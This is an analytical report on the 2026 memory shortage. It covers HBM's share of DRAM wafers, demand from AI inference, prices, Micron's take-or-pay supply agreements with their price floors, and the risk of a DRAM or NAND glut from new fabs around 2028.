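HBM can worsen a glut as well as a shortage. If demand for HBM then disappeared, the fab could move the 20 wafers back to conventional DRAM. Conventional output would rise 25%, from 80 units to 100, and on the same assumption the price would fall by two-thirds. A new fab takes years to add supply, but this supply could arrive much sooner because the building and most of the tools already exist. If the maker had meanwhile added capacity for ten more HBM wafers and switched that too, output would reach 110 units, 37.5% above the level during the shortage.

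It is realistic to assume that a fifth of all wafers move to HBM. Counterpoint put third-quarter DRAM revenue at nearly $200 billion and the average price at $1.90 per gigabit, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. This implies shipments of about 105 billion gigabits, or roughly 400 billion a year. TrendForce forecast in May 2025 that HBM shipments would exceed 30 billion gigabits in 2026. HBM would then be about 7.5% of all DRAM by bits and, if each bit takes three times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM, use almost 20% of the wafers. The HBM forecast is old and the other numbers are rounded, so the true share could be several points higher or lower.

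The simple example leaves out the gradual rise in bits per wafer. In December 2025, Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more DRAM bits in 2026 than in 2025. The shortage arose because demand grew even faster.

### Demand beyond HBM

Inference, or running a trained model, increasingly uses ordinary memory too. The KV cache grows with the length of a conversation and soon takes up too much HBM. *Swarm* (2026), a paper on storing these caches, describes a system with three levels. HBM holds what the processor needs immediately. The server's DRAM, which has about ten times the capacity, holds caches that will be needed again soon. Slower, cheaper solid-state drives hold the rest.

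When a user returns to a conversation, the server can load the saved cache instead of reprocessing the whole text. This is especially useful for long documents and for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *HBF Sucks?* (2026), a study of flash memory for AI servers, describes moving caches to solid-state drives as standard practice and notes that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek does this in its commercial service. Longer conversations can therefore raise demand for DDR5 and NAND flash even if AI companies buy no more HBM.

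Agents also need more central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. Between calls to the language model, an agent may search the web, run code or query a database, and most of that work runs on CPUs with conventional DRAM. In tests of tool-heavy tasks, *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) found that CPU work accounted for up to 88% of the time a user waits. Leaving GPUs idle while they wait for CPUs is expensive, so data centres are adding CPUs.

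Analysts disagree on how many CPUs are needed per GPU. TrendForce (2026) describes a shift from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four or fewer, while TechInsights sees a shift from one for every four towards equal numbers. Counterpoint estimates a change from one for every four to one for every two, according to 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) ("Global DRAM revenue surges 369%"). The three firms may be counting different kinds of server, but they all see the number of CPUs per GPU rising.

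CPUs also come with more memory. Each CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, about three times as much as in the previous generation. Even with the largest possible HBM4 stacks, two Rubin GPUs would have about 1 terabyte of HBM between them, so a system with one CPU for every two GPUs holds more conventional DRAM than HBM. The HBM would still take about twice as many wafers to make as the conventional DRAM.

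Some of this memory is LPDDR5, which phones also use. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket* that Nvidia plans to put LPDDR5 in its inference processors by the end of 2026 because it uses less power. Nvidia will therefore compete for it directly with Apple and every Android phone maker. Roytburg also cites analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, who estimate that servers account for 60–70% of memory demand, at least twice their share before AI spending took off.

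TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that HBM and standard server modules together will take 51% of DRAM bits in 2026. If HBM's share is about 7.5%, server modules will take more than 40%. Not all of these modules go into AI servers, but they use roughly twice as many wafers as HBM.

### Prices, shipments and inventories up to the third quarter of 2026

HBM was already tightening the market before prices surged. Early in 2025, Micron told investors that HBM production was restricting the supply of other DRAM. Prices rose most steeply later, when cloud companies began ordering much more DDR5.

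Before the last quarter of 2025, DRAM prices had never risen by much more than 35% in one quarter, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak* (2026). That quarter they rose 53–58%. Conventional DRAM contract prices then rose 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026, and TrendForce forecast another 58–63% for the second. Together, these increases would make prices nearly five times as high within nine months. The contract price of one common product, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, rose by a similar multiple, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar.

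Few people expected increases this large. In January 2026, analysts whose forecasts S&P Global collected expected Samsung's revenue per bit of conventional DRAM to rise 116% over the whole year, but Samsung's prices rose 90% in the first quarter alone.

DRAM revenue rose another 24.5% in the third quarter, to more than $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), which reports TrendForce's ranking. 박 (2026) writes in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* ("Third-quarter DRAM sales up 24.5%") that North American cloud companies kept ordering server modules even after finishing negotiations on multi-year supply agreements.

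Counterpoint estimates that revenue in the same quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier and that shipments rose about 4% from the previous quarter, according to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026). Shipments grew by more than 4% over the year. If they grew by the 20% that Micron had forecast for 2026, the average price nearly quadrupled. TrendForce's revenue figure and Counterpoint's shipments imply that prices rose about 20% from the previous quarter, much more slowly than in the first half of the year but still a large increase by past standards.

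NAND flash has followed a similar path. Choi (2026) reports in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* that third-quarter NAND revenue was around 400% higher than a year earlier on only 14% more bits, so the price per bit more than quadrupled. HBM contains no flash, so the shift of DRAM wafers to HBM cannot directly explain this rise, but data-centre orders for solid-state drives can. This rise is some of the clearest evidence that AI demand has spread beyond HBM.

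Prices rose this much even though the measured shortfall was small. In July 2026, TrendForce estimated that DRAM supply for the year was only 1–2% below demand. A gap that small can raise prices sharply if most buyers would rather pay more than go without. The estimate probably understates how much memory buyers wanted, because high prices had already led phone and PC makers to order less.

Makers also had little stock to fill the gap. Micron reported in December 2025 that it held less than 120 days of DRAM inventory. Inventory includes materials and unfinished chips as well as finished products, so only part of this stock was ready to ship. In the glut of early 2023, the industry held 217 days' worth.

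The higher prices have shifted large cloud providers' spending toward memory. TrendForce estimated in August 2026 that DRAM and NAND flash would take 47% of those companies' capital spending in 2026. It forecast 68% for 2027, on the assumption that total capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. If total capital spending in 2025 was 100, these figures imply that spending on everything except memory, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would be 105 in 2026 and 95 in 2027. That would be a fall of about 9% in a year when total capital spending rose 50%.

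Later revisions make 68% look too high. In October, TrendForce raised its forecast of spending by nine large cloud providers to $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). If the August forecast covered the same companies, its figure for their 2027 memory spending was about $940 billion, less than 63% of the new total. In November, TrendForce lowered its forecast of 2027 memory revenue because some cloud providers had started cutting orders for server memory and solid-state drives, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) ("TrendForce lowers its 2027 memory forecast"). Other providers quickly took up the DRAM, but total NAND demand is still expected to fall.

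### When ordinary DRAM became more profitable than HBM

HBM used to be more profitable than ordinary memory, which gave makers a clear reason to move wafers to it. Sebastien Naji, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, said HBM sold for three to four times the price of ordinary DDR memory, with gross margins well above those of conventional DRAM (Naji, in *Total Recall*).

Conventional DRAM prices then overtook HBM prices. By December 2025, Micron had agreed on the price and volume of all the HBM it would make in 2026, so it could not charge more as DDR5 became scarce and HBM's value rose. SK hynix had signed multi-year agreements earlier than its rivals, at prices that soon looked low. HBM prices were lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, partly because HBM3E was getting cheaper and HBM4 was late, according to GamesBeat's *DRAM chip prices expected to rise again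 as agentic AI grows* (2026), which draws on Counterpoint's research. In June, TechInsights found HBM selling at close to the same price per bit as conventional DRAM.

If a wafer yields a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary memory, HBM has to sell for three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue. The table applies this rule to three estimates of HBM's price.

| Estimate | HBM price per bit, relative to conventional DRAM | Revenue per wafer, relative to conventional DRAM |
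|---|---|---|
| Naji, before the reversal | 3–4 times | 1–1.3 times |
| TechInsights, June 2026 | about the same | about one-third |
| Counterpoint, October 2026 | about 2 times | about two-thirds |

The last row compares an average DRAM price of about $2 per gigabit with the roughly $4 that Counterpoint said HBM4 was heading towards. HBM would compare even less favourably on profit than on revenue, because stacking and packaging cost extra.

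Company results followed the same pattern. SK hynix sells the most HBM, and its DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 214% higher than a year earlier. Revenue grew 690% at Nanya, which concentrates on ordinary DRAM, and 716% at CXMT, though CXMT was also adding capacity. SK hynix's share of the market fell from 39% to 26% over that year. It recovered some of the loss in the third quarter, when the price of the DRAM it sells to North American cloud companies rose sharply.

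Across the market, HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 凤凰网科技. DDR revenue rose 500% and LPDDR revenue nearly 400%.

Moving wafers to HBM raises DDR5 prices, so high DDR5 prices do not by themselves show that HBM is no longer the cause. But at mid-2026 prices, a maker that was free to choose would have moved wafers back to ordinary DRAM, and the shortage would have eased. Makers had reasons not to, because they had existing commitments and hoped for better HBM prices in 2027. Meanwhile, cloud companies were buying large amounts of the remaining DDR5, and their orders were also using up the supply of solid-state drives, a market that does not involve HBM. Howell's account of the shortage, which begins with HBM, is therefore right that AI is behind it but too narrow about the kind of memory AI needs.

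HBM is likely to become more expensive again as makers negotiate new prices. TrendForce puts the 2027 price of HBM4 at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Even $5.50 is less than three times the average DRAM price of late 2026, so a wafer of ordinary DRAM could still earn more than a wafer of HBM unless ordinary DRAM gets cheaper.

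## What do the long-term agreements commit each side to?

Under Micron's new agreements, a customer promises to buy a set amount of memory every year, usually until the end of 2030, and to pay even if it no longer wants the memory. Micron promises to supply that amount, and in most agreements it also accepts a maximum price in exchange for a minimum one. Samsung, SK hynix and the large flash makers are signing multi-year contracts too, but Micron has published more of its terms than anyone else.

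### From quarterly talks to five-year contracts

Memory makers have used the name "long-term agreement" for years, but Mehrotra told an investor forum in Utah on 10 August 2026 that it was the wrong name for the older agreements. Those lasted only 12 months and did not oblige the customer to buy anything, according to 박 (2026), in *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* ("The secret of memory's long-term supply contracts, revealed by Micron's chairman"). The two sides renegotiated the price every quarter, and the customer could order less if demand fell.

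Mehrotra is promoting the new contracts to investors, and he slightly overstates how much they differ from the old ones. Some customers were already paying in advance. edgar.tools' *Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities* (2025), an extract from Micron's annual filing, shows $778 million of revenue in the 2025 financial year from shipments against customer prepayments and similar liabilities. Micron's HBM agreements for 2026 also set price and volume in advance, though only for that one year. But the same filing shows that ordinary prices were not firm. In August 2025 Micron had set aside $1.19 billion for amounts it expected to owe customers, including price adjustments and returns.

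When Micron's financial quarter ended on 28 May 2026, customers had committed to a minimum of just over $5 billion under new contracts, which Micron calls strategic customer agreements (SCAs). By 24 June the figure was about $100 billion, according to the transcript in Platform Aeronaut's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*. Customers signed almost all of this first large batch within four weeks, when DRAM prices had already risen several-fold. In June there were 16 SCAs: four with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and nine with smaller companies in the car industry.

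### What the clauses require

Most of the agreements run from 2026 to the end of 2030, while those with the car industry generally last three years. By 30 September Micron had also signed some that run into 2031, according to the call transcript in 鲍's *美光电话会* ("Micron's earnings call"). Each agreement sets a binding volume for every year, so a customer can't put off all its purchases until the last year in the hope that prices will have fallen.

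The agreed volumes are smaller than customers wanted. Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, told analysts that his team had spent much of the negotiations explaining why the company could not promise more, according to AllMind's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*. The agreements cover DRAM and NAND flash, and HBM for the customers that need it.

Under the take-or-pay clause, a customer that commits to 100 units but needs only 60 must still pay for all 100. If it takes delivery of the 40 spare units and uses them the following year instead of buying on the open market, prices there will fall further.

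In many of the large long-term agreements, the two sides still negotiate a price each quarter according to market conditions, but it has to stay between a floor and a ceiling. Suppose the floor is 75 and the ceiling is 100. If the market price is 90, the customer pays about 90. If the market price rises to 120, the customer pays 100, and if it falls to 40, the customer pays 75.

For existing products, Micron's largest agreements generally set the price ceiling at the market price of the second quarter of 2026. Customers have already gained, because DRAM prices rose roughly another 20% in the third quarter. Micron said in September that it was negotiating any agreement involving new pricing at higher prices, in line with the market.

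Micron has not published its price floors. Mehrotra said only that they allow a gross margin "well above our peak quarterly margins in any past cycle". 虎嗅网's *内存厂还会有周期吗？* (2026) ("Will memory makers still have cycles?"), an analysis of the agreements, assumes a margin of 62%. In the quarter that ended in May, Micron (2026) reported $41.46 billion in revenue and $6.4 billion in production costs, or about $15.40 of cost for every $100 of sales. If costs stayed the same, goods that sold for $100 that quarter could sell for about $41 and still leave a 62% margin. Market prices could therefore fall by 59% from their level that spring before the floor took effect. The real floors may well be higher, and they will differ between products, but they protect Micron against a crash and do little about an ordinary decline.

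A floor fixed in dollars also protects a smaller margin if costs rise. Micron expects its average cost per bit of DRAM to increase as it opens new fabs and moves to more complex products. At that $41 floor, a one-fifth rise in cost would shrink the margin from 62% to about 55%.

Some agreements fix the volume but leave the price to the market instead of setting a price band. In June, Micron said that agreements with a fixed price or no band made up a "modest portion" of the revenue it expected from SCAs. By September, agreements priced entirely by the market accounted for a quarter of that revenue, so the share without a price floor seems to have grown as Micron signed more customers.

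The agreements also leave the prices of new products unsettled. Micron can charge a premium for later types such as DDR6, LPDDR6 and new generations of HBM, but the two sides still have to negotiate how much. By 2029 and 2030 these could make up much of what Micron ships, so neither Micron nor the customers who have committed to a volume for those years yet know what price a good part of it will sell for.

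Customers also put up money as security. In June the total was $22 billion, with about $18 billion in cash and $4 billion in letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the customer does not. By the end of September the total was $32 billion, most of it in cash. The deposits are unrestricted, according to S&P Global (2026), so Micron can use the money until it returns it. Micron returns the deposits on an agreed schedule, mostly in the second half of the contract. They are not advance payments for memory, and Micron does not count them as revenue or free cash flow.

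Fortune (2026) wrote that customers who withdraw do not get their money back. Sadana described stricter terms, with no clause that lets a customer withdraw. If a customer fails to buy, Micron can deduct what it is owed from the deposit, and the customer remains liable for the rest.

| Clause | What Micron has disclosed | What it has not |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Mostly to the end of 2030, three years for the car industry | The end date of each agreement |
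| Volume | Binding for every year | The amount each customer must buy |
| Price | Usually a quarterly price within a band, with ceilings near the market price of spring 2026 | The floors |
| Security | $32 billion in total by September, mostly cash | How much each customer has paid |
| Failure to buy | The full price is still due, and Micron can draw on the deposit | How it would pursue the remainder |

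Micron also hasn't named the customers. Fortune says the four largest are "hyperscalers", or very large cloud providers, but Micron has confirmed only that some of its customers under these agreements are hyperscalers. Burke and colleagues infer that Nvidia has almost certainly signed such contracts with the memory makers. Micron has explained in detail what happens if a customer doesn't buy, but has said much less about what it would owe a customer if it failed to deliver.

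### How much memory is under contract

Makers report their coverage in different units and often combine signed contracts with those they hope to sign. The table separates the two as far as the companies' statements allow.

| Maker | Date of figures | Signed | Planned or under negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | 24 June 2026 | 16 agreements: about 20% of DRAM volume and a third of NAND volume | Half of revenue or more |
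| Micron | 30 September 2026 | 26 agreements: more than 35% of revenue to 2030 | Possibly half of revenue |
| Samsung | By September 2026 | Five largest data-centre customers, share not given | Five more large customers; 60–70% of capacity in all |
| SK hynix | October 2026 | More than 50% of 2027–28 capacity | Nearly all DRAM and HBM to 2029, including what is signed |
| SanDisk | By September 2026 | Share not given separately | 50% of bits in 2027 and 67% in 2028 |
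| Kioxia | By September 2026 | Share not given separately | 50% of volume in 2028 |

The gap between the last two columns is widest at SK hynix. On its October call, the company said it had effectively sold all the DRAM and HBM it would make until 2029, counting both the volume under contract and the volume still under negotiation. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* ("Mixed forecasts for next year's memory market"; 권, 2026) reports this claim and also that the signed share is a little over half and covers only 2027 and 2028. Customers who are still negotiating can withdraw without penalty.

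Samsung's 60–70% is also a target, and the company had finished agreements with only five customers when it gave the figure. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) put the industry's coverage in October at up to 70%, the top of Samsung's planned range. SK hynix and Micron have disclosed signed shares well below that.

SanDisk and Kioxia, an American and a Japanese flash maker, are also moving toward long-term agreements. Burke and colleagues report that SanDisk is allocating half of its 2027 output and two-thirds of its 2028 output to them, though these allocations could include contracts that SanDisk still expects to sign. They quote Kioxia as being "on track" for half of its 2028 volume, so it had not yet reached that share.

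In September, Micron said customers had committed to more than 75% of its output for 2027. That is more than twice the share of revenue it expects from the SCAs up to 2030, so the figure probably includes shorter commitments, such as annual deals for HBM. These shorter commitments help Micron in 2027 but would not protect it in a slump that starts in 2028.

The guaranteed minimum is smaller still. Accounting rules require Micron to disclose the revenue it would receive if customers bought only the minimum volumes at the minimum prices. In September this came to about $150 billion, or about $35 billion a year over the four and a quarter years to the end of 2030. Micron's revenue in the quarter to 3 September was $54.2 billion, a rate of $217 billion a year, so the contracts guarantee about a sixth of that rate. Micron expects to receive well over the minimum, but the minimum is the relevant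 figure in a crash.

### What a floor does for the maker

Suppose a maker spends 50 on each unit of memory, and the market price falls from 100 to 40. Without contracts, it loses 10 a unit. If half of its output is under contract with a floor of 75, its average price is halfway between 75 and 40, or 57.5, and it earns 7.5 a unit. The table shows how quickly that profit shrinks if the contracts are weaker.

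| Contracts covering half of output | Average price | Profit per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 75 | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| Floor of 75 on three-quarters of the contracts, market price on the rest | 53.1 | 3.1 |
| Floor of 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Floor of 75, renegotiated to 50 | 45 | −5 |
| No floor | 40 | −10 |

The contracts in the last row still oblige customers to take half of the output, which keeps the fab busy, but without a price floor the maker loses as much per unit as it would with no contracts.

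The share of output a maker needs under contract to break even is

(cost − market price) ÷ (floor − market price).

With a floor of 75, the maker would need 10 ÷ 35, or about 29%, of its output under the floor. With a floor of 60, it would need 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. If the market price dropped to 30 instead of 40, the share needed with a floor of 75 would rise to 44%.

These calculations assume that the maker sells everything it makes and that its unit cost stays at 50. In a real slump, customers without contracts buy less and the maker idles some of its lines, as Micron did in 2023. This spreads its fixed costs over fewer units, so its unit cost and the break-even share both rise.

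In this example, the contracts' share of revenue also differs from their share of output. Once the market price has fallen to 40, contracts for half of the output at 75 bring in 65% of the revenue. If the market price is 150 and the ceiling is 100, the same half brings in only 40%. A company that reports 35% of its revenue from contracts when prices are high could therefore see that share grow much larger in a slump without signing new ones.

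### Running 2023 again with today's contracts

虎嗅网's analysis applied the new terms to Micron's 2023 financial year, its worst in recent years. It kept that year's volumes, production costs and expenses but assumed that half of revenue came from contracts with a floor that gave a 62% gross margin. Micron's gross margin that year was −9.1%, and its free cash flow was −$6.1 billion. With the contracts, both would have been positive. The analysis found that Micron would have needed such contracts to cover 41–49% of its revenue to get through the year, and that contracts on these terms would also have prevented the losses of 2009 and 2016.

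The test's starting figures match Micron's accounts. Revenue was $15.54 billion, and a margin of −9.1% implies production costs of about $16.95 billion, so Micron was selling at about 92% of cost on average. The test assumes that customers with contracts would have paid enough to leave Micron a 62% margin. That price is 263% of cost, or about 2.9 times the market price.

With a floor that high, putting half of Micron's volume under contract would have nearly doubled its revenue to about $30 billion, and contracting about a fifth would have been enough to cancel the net loss. Those results do not fit the 41–49% in the analysis. The numbers do fit if "half of revenue" means half of the revenue after the floor has raised it, which is only about a quarter of the volume because each contracted unit brings in 2.9 times as much as an uncontracted one. The table reconstructs the test on this reading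 and adds a case in which customers get the floor cut in half.

| Micron, 2023 financial year ($bn) | Actual | A quarter of volume at the floor | Same volume, floor halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 15.5 | 23.1 | 17.3 |
| Gross profit | −1.4 | 6.1 | 0.3 |
| Net result, before any extra tax | −5.8 | 1.7 | −4.1 |

On this reading, Micron may already have enough coverage to withstand a repeat of 2023. It expects more than 35% of its revenue to 2030 to come from SCAs, and three-quarters of that revenue has a defined pricing framework, usually with a floor. These frameworks therefore cover about 26% of total revenue. If Micron's contract prices are close to its average price, they also cover about 26% of volume, slightly more than the test requires. Investors could easily misread the analysis's 40–50% benchmark as a share of today's sales, which would make Micron look much further from safety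 than it is.

However, the result holds only if customers pay. In the test, they would have paid Micron about $7.5 billion more in one year than the same memory cost on the open market. With the floor halved, they would still have paid about 40% above the market price, and Micron would have lost more than $4 billion.

### Will customers keep paying if prices fall?

The deposits alone would not hold customers to their contracts if prices fell far enough. The $32 billion of security is about 21% of the $150 billion that customers must pay at minimum. In the earlier example, with a floor of 75, the deposit would be 16 a unit. When the market price is 40, a customer that breaks its contract saves 35 a unit and loses 16. The deposit outweighs the saving only while the market price is above 59. Below that, the customer's reasons to stay are Micron's legal claim to the rest of the money and its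 own need for future supply from Micron.

Micron will also have returned much of the cash by the end of the decade. It repays most of the deposits in the second half of the term, so the largest repayments on a typical five-year agreement would come from mid-2028 onwards, and TrendForce expects prices to fall that year. The remaining obligations will shrink over the same period, so the security could still cover about a fifth of them, but Micron hasn't published the repayment schedule.

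Earlier slumps in memory are a poor guide to what customers would do now, because customers rarely had binding multi-year contracts to break when they cut orders in 2018 and 2019, and again in 2022 and 2023. Micron had nothing to enforce under its old agreements. According to 虎嗅网, Mehrotra later recalled that large customers in the 2023 slump had forced the price of 8 gigabytes of DRAM down from around $30 to around $10.

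Contract chipmakers, or foundries, had stronger agreements when their own boom ended. During the 2021 shortage, chip designers promised to buy fixed numbers of wafers for several years, and some paid in advance. When demand weakened in 2023, these contracts did not keep the factories of GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, full. The company collected payments from customers that had taken fewer wafers than they promised, and it reworked agreements with some of them, for example by spreading the purchases over a longer period.

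The closest precedent is polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels. It was so scarce in 2008 that the spot price went above $400 a kilogram, and panel makers signed take-or-pay contracts, some lasting ten years or more. New factories then opened, many of them in China, and by late 2012 the price was below $20. Many buyers renegotiated or stopped buying. The German producer Wacker Chemie kept advance payments and collected damages from solar customers whose contracts ended early.

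In one of these disputes, the American polysilicon producer Hemlock Semiconductor sued a subsidiary of the German panel maker SolarWorld in a US court for refusing to keep buying at the contract price. The subsidiary argued that it was excused because Chinese subsidies had caused prices to collapse. The court rejected that argument and awarded Hemlock about $793 million, including interest. An appeals court upheld the judgment in August 2017 (*Hemlock Semiconductor v. SolarWorld Industries Sachsen*). The courts had upheld the take-or-pay clause in full, but it was of limited use because SolarWorld had by then been insolvent for three months and could not pay.

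In response to such comparisons, Micron says it has taken more precautions. Sadana told analysts that the SCAs cannot be cancelled, that the deposits show customers' good faith, and that deducting from a deposit is only one of the available remedies. Micron's argument is clearly right when the SCAs are compared with the old memory agreements, but it is weaker for the polysilicon contracts, which were also binding and many of which included advance payments.

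The better reason to expect a different outcome is that the customers include the largest cloud providers, which have far more money than the solar companies of 2012 had and for which memory is only one of many costs. Smaller AI companies are more of a risk. Neoclouds, which rent out AI processors and often depend on borrowed money, make up about 8% of the overall market, according to Samsung executive Kim Yong-kwan, who argued at a conference in November that their financial problems could do little damage to the AI industry. But the memory makers have not said how much of the contracted memory neoclouds account for.

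But a rich customer can also bargain. Four very large buyers account for an important part of Micron's agreements, and Micron will want to sell them memory outside those agreements and sign new ones after 2030. If the market price fell far below the floor, such a customer could, without breaching the contract, ask for a lower price now in exchange for a longer term, or for permission to swap this year's DDR5 for a later product whose price is still open. Micron has already extended two agreements by a year, though conditions were much better then. Nobody would call such a deal a default, but it would have the same effect on that year's profit as the renegotiated floor in the example, where the maker goes from earning 7.5 a unit to losing 5.

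So far, customers have had no reason to try to get out of these agreements. Micron set most of its price ceilings at spring 2026 levels, and market prices are still higher, so customers save money by keeping the agreements. Some Chinese cloud providers cut server DRAM orders late in 2026, but 권 reports that those orders were outside the long-term contracts.

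## Is enough new capacity coming to cause another glut?

Memory makers have started building enough new factories to cause a DRAM glut from about 2028 if AI demand stops growing, with or without long-term agreements. The same could happen in NAND flash during 2027.

### What the largest makers are building

| Project | Construction | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, South Korea | Began April 2024 | Cleanroom opened in 2025; SK hynix sped up mass production in 2026 |
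| Micron Tongluo, Taiwan | Bought with a finished cleanroom, March 2026 | Meaningful shipments in mid-2027 |
| Micron's first new Idaho fab | Began September 2022 | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| SK hynix Yongin, South Korea | Began February 2025 | From 2028 |
| Samsung's fifth Pyeongtaek plant, South Korea | Resumed after a November 2025 decision | 2028 |

Silicon Almanac takes the dates for M15X and Micron's two projects from the companies' announcements. The 2028 date for Yongin comes from *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026).

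Several of these projects are late because of the last slump. When Micron broke ground in Idaho, it expected to make DRAM there in 2025. Three years later, it expected the first wafers in the second half of 2027, and it has since moved that date up to the middle of the year. SK hynix planned to start building M15X in October 2022 but waited until the end of April 2024, then scheduled 19 months for construction. At that pace, a start in 2022 would have finished the cleanroom by mid-2024, about a year before spot prices took off. Samsung stopped work on its fifth Pyeongtaek plant in early 2024 and resumed only after prices began to soar.

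### From groundbreaking to saleable chips

A builder first lays foundations that limit vibration and puts up the shell of the fab. Contractors then fit out the cleanroom with air filters, power, very pure water and gas lines. Once the cleanroom is ready, the maker installs and calibrates its production tools and runs test wafers. A DRAM wafer goes through hundreds of steps over roughly three months. The maker then tests the chips, cuts them apart and packages them, and large customers test samples before they order in volume. Early wafers contain more faulty chips than later ones.

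If the Idaho fab produces its first wafers in mid-2027, customers will probably receive few chips from it before the end of that year. Micron executives said in September that meaningful new supply may not begin to arrive until 2028.

Buying a finished cleanroom lets a memory maker start installing tools right away. Micron expects meaningful shipments from Tongluo about 15 months after closing the purchase, while its Idaho site will have taken almost five years to produce its first wafers. That comparison overstates the time saved, because the slump delayed Idaho. According to a Korean newspaper report cited by Silicon Almanac, the time saved is more than a year. But few companies have a suitable cleanroom to sell, so the industry can't add much capacity this way.

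### How much the makers are spending

Micron's spending plans have grown along with prices. In December 2025 it expected to invest about $20 billion in its 2026 financial year, up from about $14 billion the year before. It raised the forecast to more than $25 billion in March and about $27 billion in June. The Tongluo site was the largest reason for the March increase, followed by construction in the United States.

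Micron's plans for 2027 grew even faster. In March, the company said that its spending would rise again in 2027, by more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). That implied a total of more than $35 billion. By 30 September, 鲍 reports, it planned to spend about $25 billion in the first half of the financial year and more in the second, or more than $50 billion in total.

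Micron's investment fell from about 37% of revenue to about 20% in its 2026 financial year, as revenue rose to $133.2 billion, 3.5 times the year before. Revenue grew mainly because prices did, so the lower percentage doesn't mean that Micron is adding less capacity. A new fab adds the same number of chips however much the company earns from its old ones.

The ratio of investment to revenue can be misleading, as NAND shows. TrendForce expects NAND makers to invest $29.9 billion in 2027, up 26.7%, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* ("Samsung and SK hynix face lower NAND prices next year"). That is only about 7% of the NAND revenue TrendForce forecasts. Yet TrendForce expects output to grow 25–30%, partly because makers are stacking more layers of cells and storing four bits in each cell. It fears an oversupply because output is growing while Chinese cloud providers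 are ordering less.

Longer-term plans are larger still. Micron plans to invest more than $250 billion in the United States by 2035 and has broken ground early on a fab in New York (Chen, 2026, *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*). In South Korea, President Lee Jae-myung announced an 800 trillion won (roughly $600 billion) expansion plan with Samsung and SK hynix, which *Korea's KRW800tn chip bet risks US fab pressure* (Lin, 2026) calls the country's largest ever. These totals are a poor guide to supply before 2030, because companies can delay the later stages, as they did in the last slump.

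### What 50% more capacity would mean

Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow about 50% between 2026 and 2028, or about 22% a year. Makers have brought their timetable forward by more than six months, according to Hwang's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* (2026). The present expansion is large but slower than the one before the 2007–09 glut, when combined DRAM and NAND capacity grew about 35% a year for three years.

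How much conventional DRAM the new capacity will yield depends on how much of it goes to HBM. Suppose the industry processes 100 wafers in 2026 and 150 in 2028. As in the earlier example, 20 of the 100 wafers in 2026 go to HBM, and each unit of HBM takes three times as many wafers as a unit of conventional DRAM.

| HBM wafers in 2028, out of 150 | Growth in HBM output | Growth in conventional DRAM output |
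|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 63% |
| 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 45 | 125% | 31% |
| 60 | 200% | 13% |

After two years, phone, PC and server makers will have 13% more conventional DRAM to share if HBM output triples, and 63% more if it stays flat. In the first case, the shortage could easily continue. In the second, cloud companies that had stopped increasing their HBM purchases would probably also order fewer server modules, so demand for conventional DRAM would weaken just as its supply grew most. Improvements in bits per wafer would raise both figures somewhat.

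Because of the long-term agreements, Counterpoint still doubts that prices will fall even gradually before about March 2028. Several of the new fabs will only just have started adding significant supply by then, so the forecast doesn't rule out a glut later that year.

### CXMT and YMTC

CXMT more than doubled its share of DRAM revenue in a year, and YMTC has climbed to third place in NAND by volume, according to Hwang. The city of Hefei helped found CXMT, and China's national chip investment fund has helped finance both companies. The Chinese government wants the country's phone and server companies to depend less on foreign memory, and American export controls have given it another reason. Those controls also slow both companies' expansion by making it harder for them to buy advanced tools.

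CXMT lost money every year from 2022 to 2024 and kept expanding. Its margins have since improved, and at 2026 prices new capacity is profitable enough that it needs no political motive to expand. Its ownership will matter more in a slump. Suppose the world makes 100 units of DRAM, ten of them at CXMT, and demand then falls to 90. If CXMT doubles its output to 20, the other makers have to cut production from 90 to 70, or 22%, to prevent a surplus. A cut that size is possible, since Micron made one of close to 30% in 2023, but Samsung, SK hynix and Micron would be giving up sales to a rival that was still growing. They might prefer to keep their fabs running and let the price fall.

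Like China, other countries have kept memory makers going for strategic reasons. Germany, South Korea and Taiwan all prepared rescues in 2008. But Chinese makers now have more room to grow than companies needing rescue did then.

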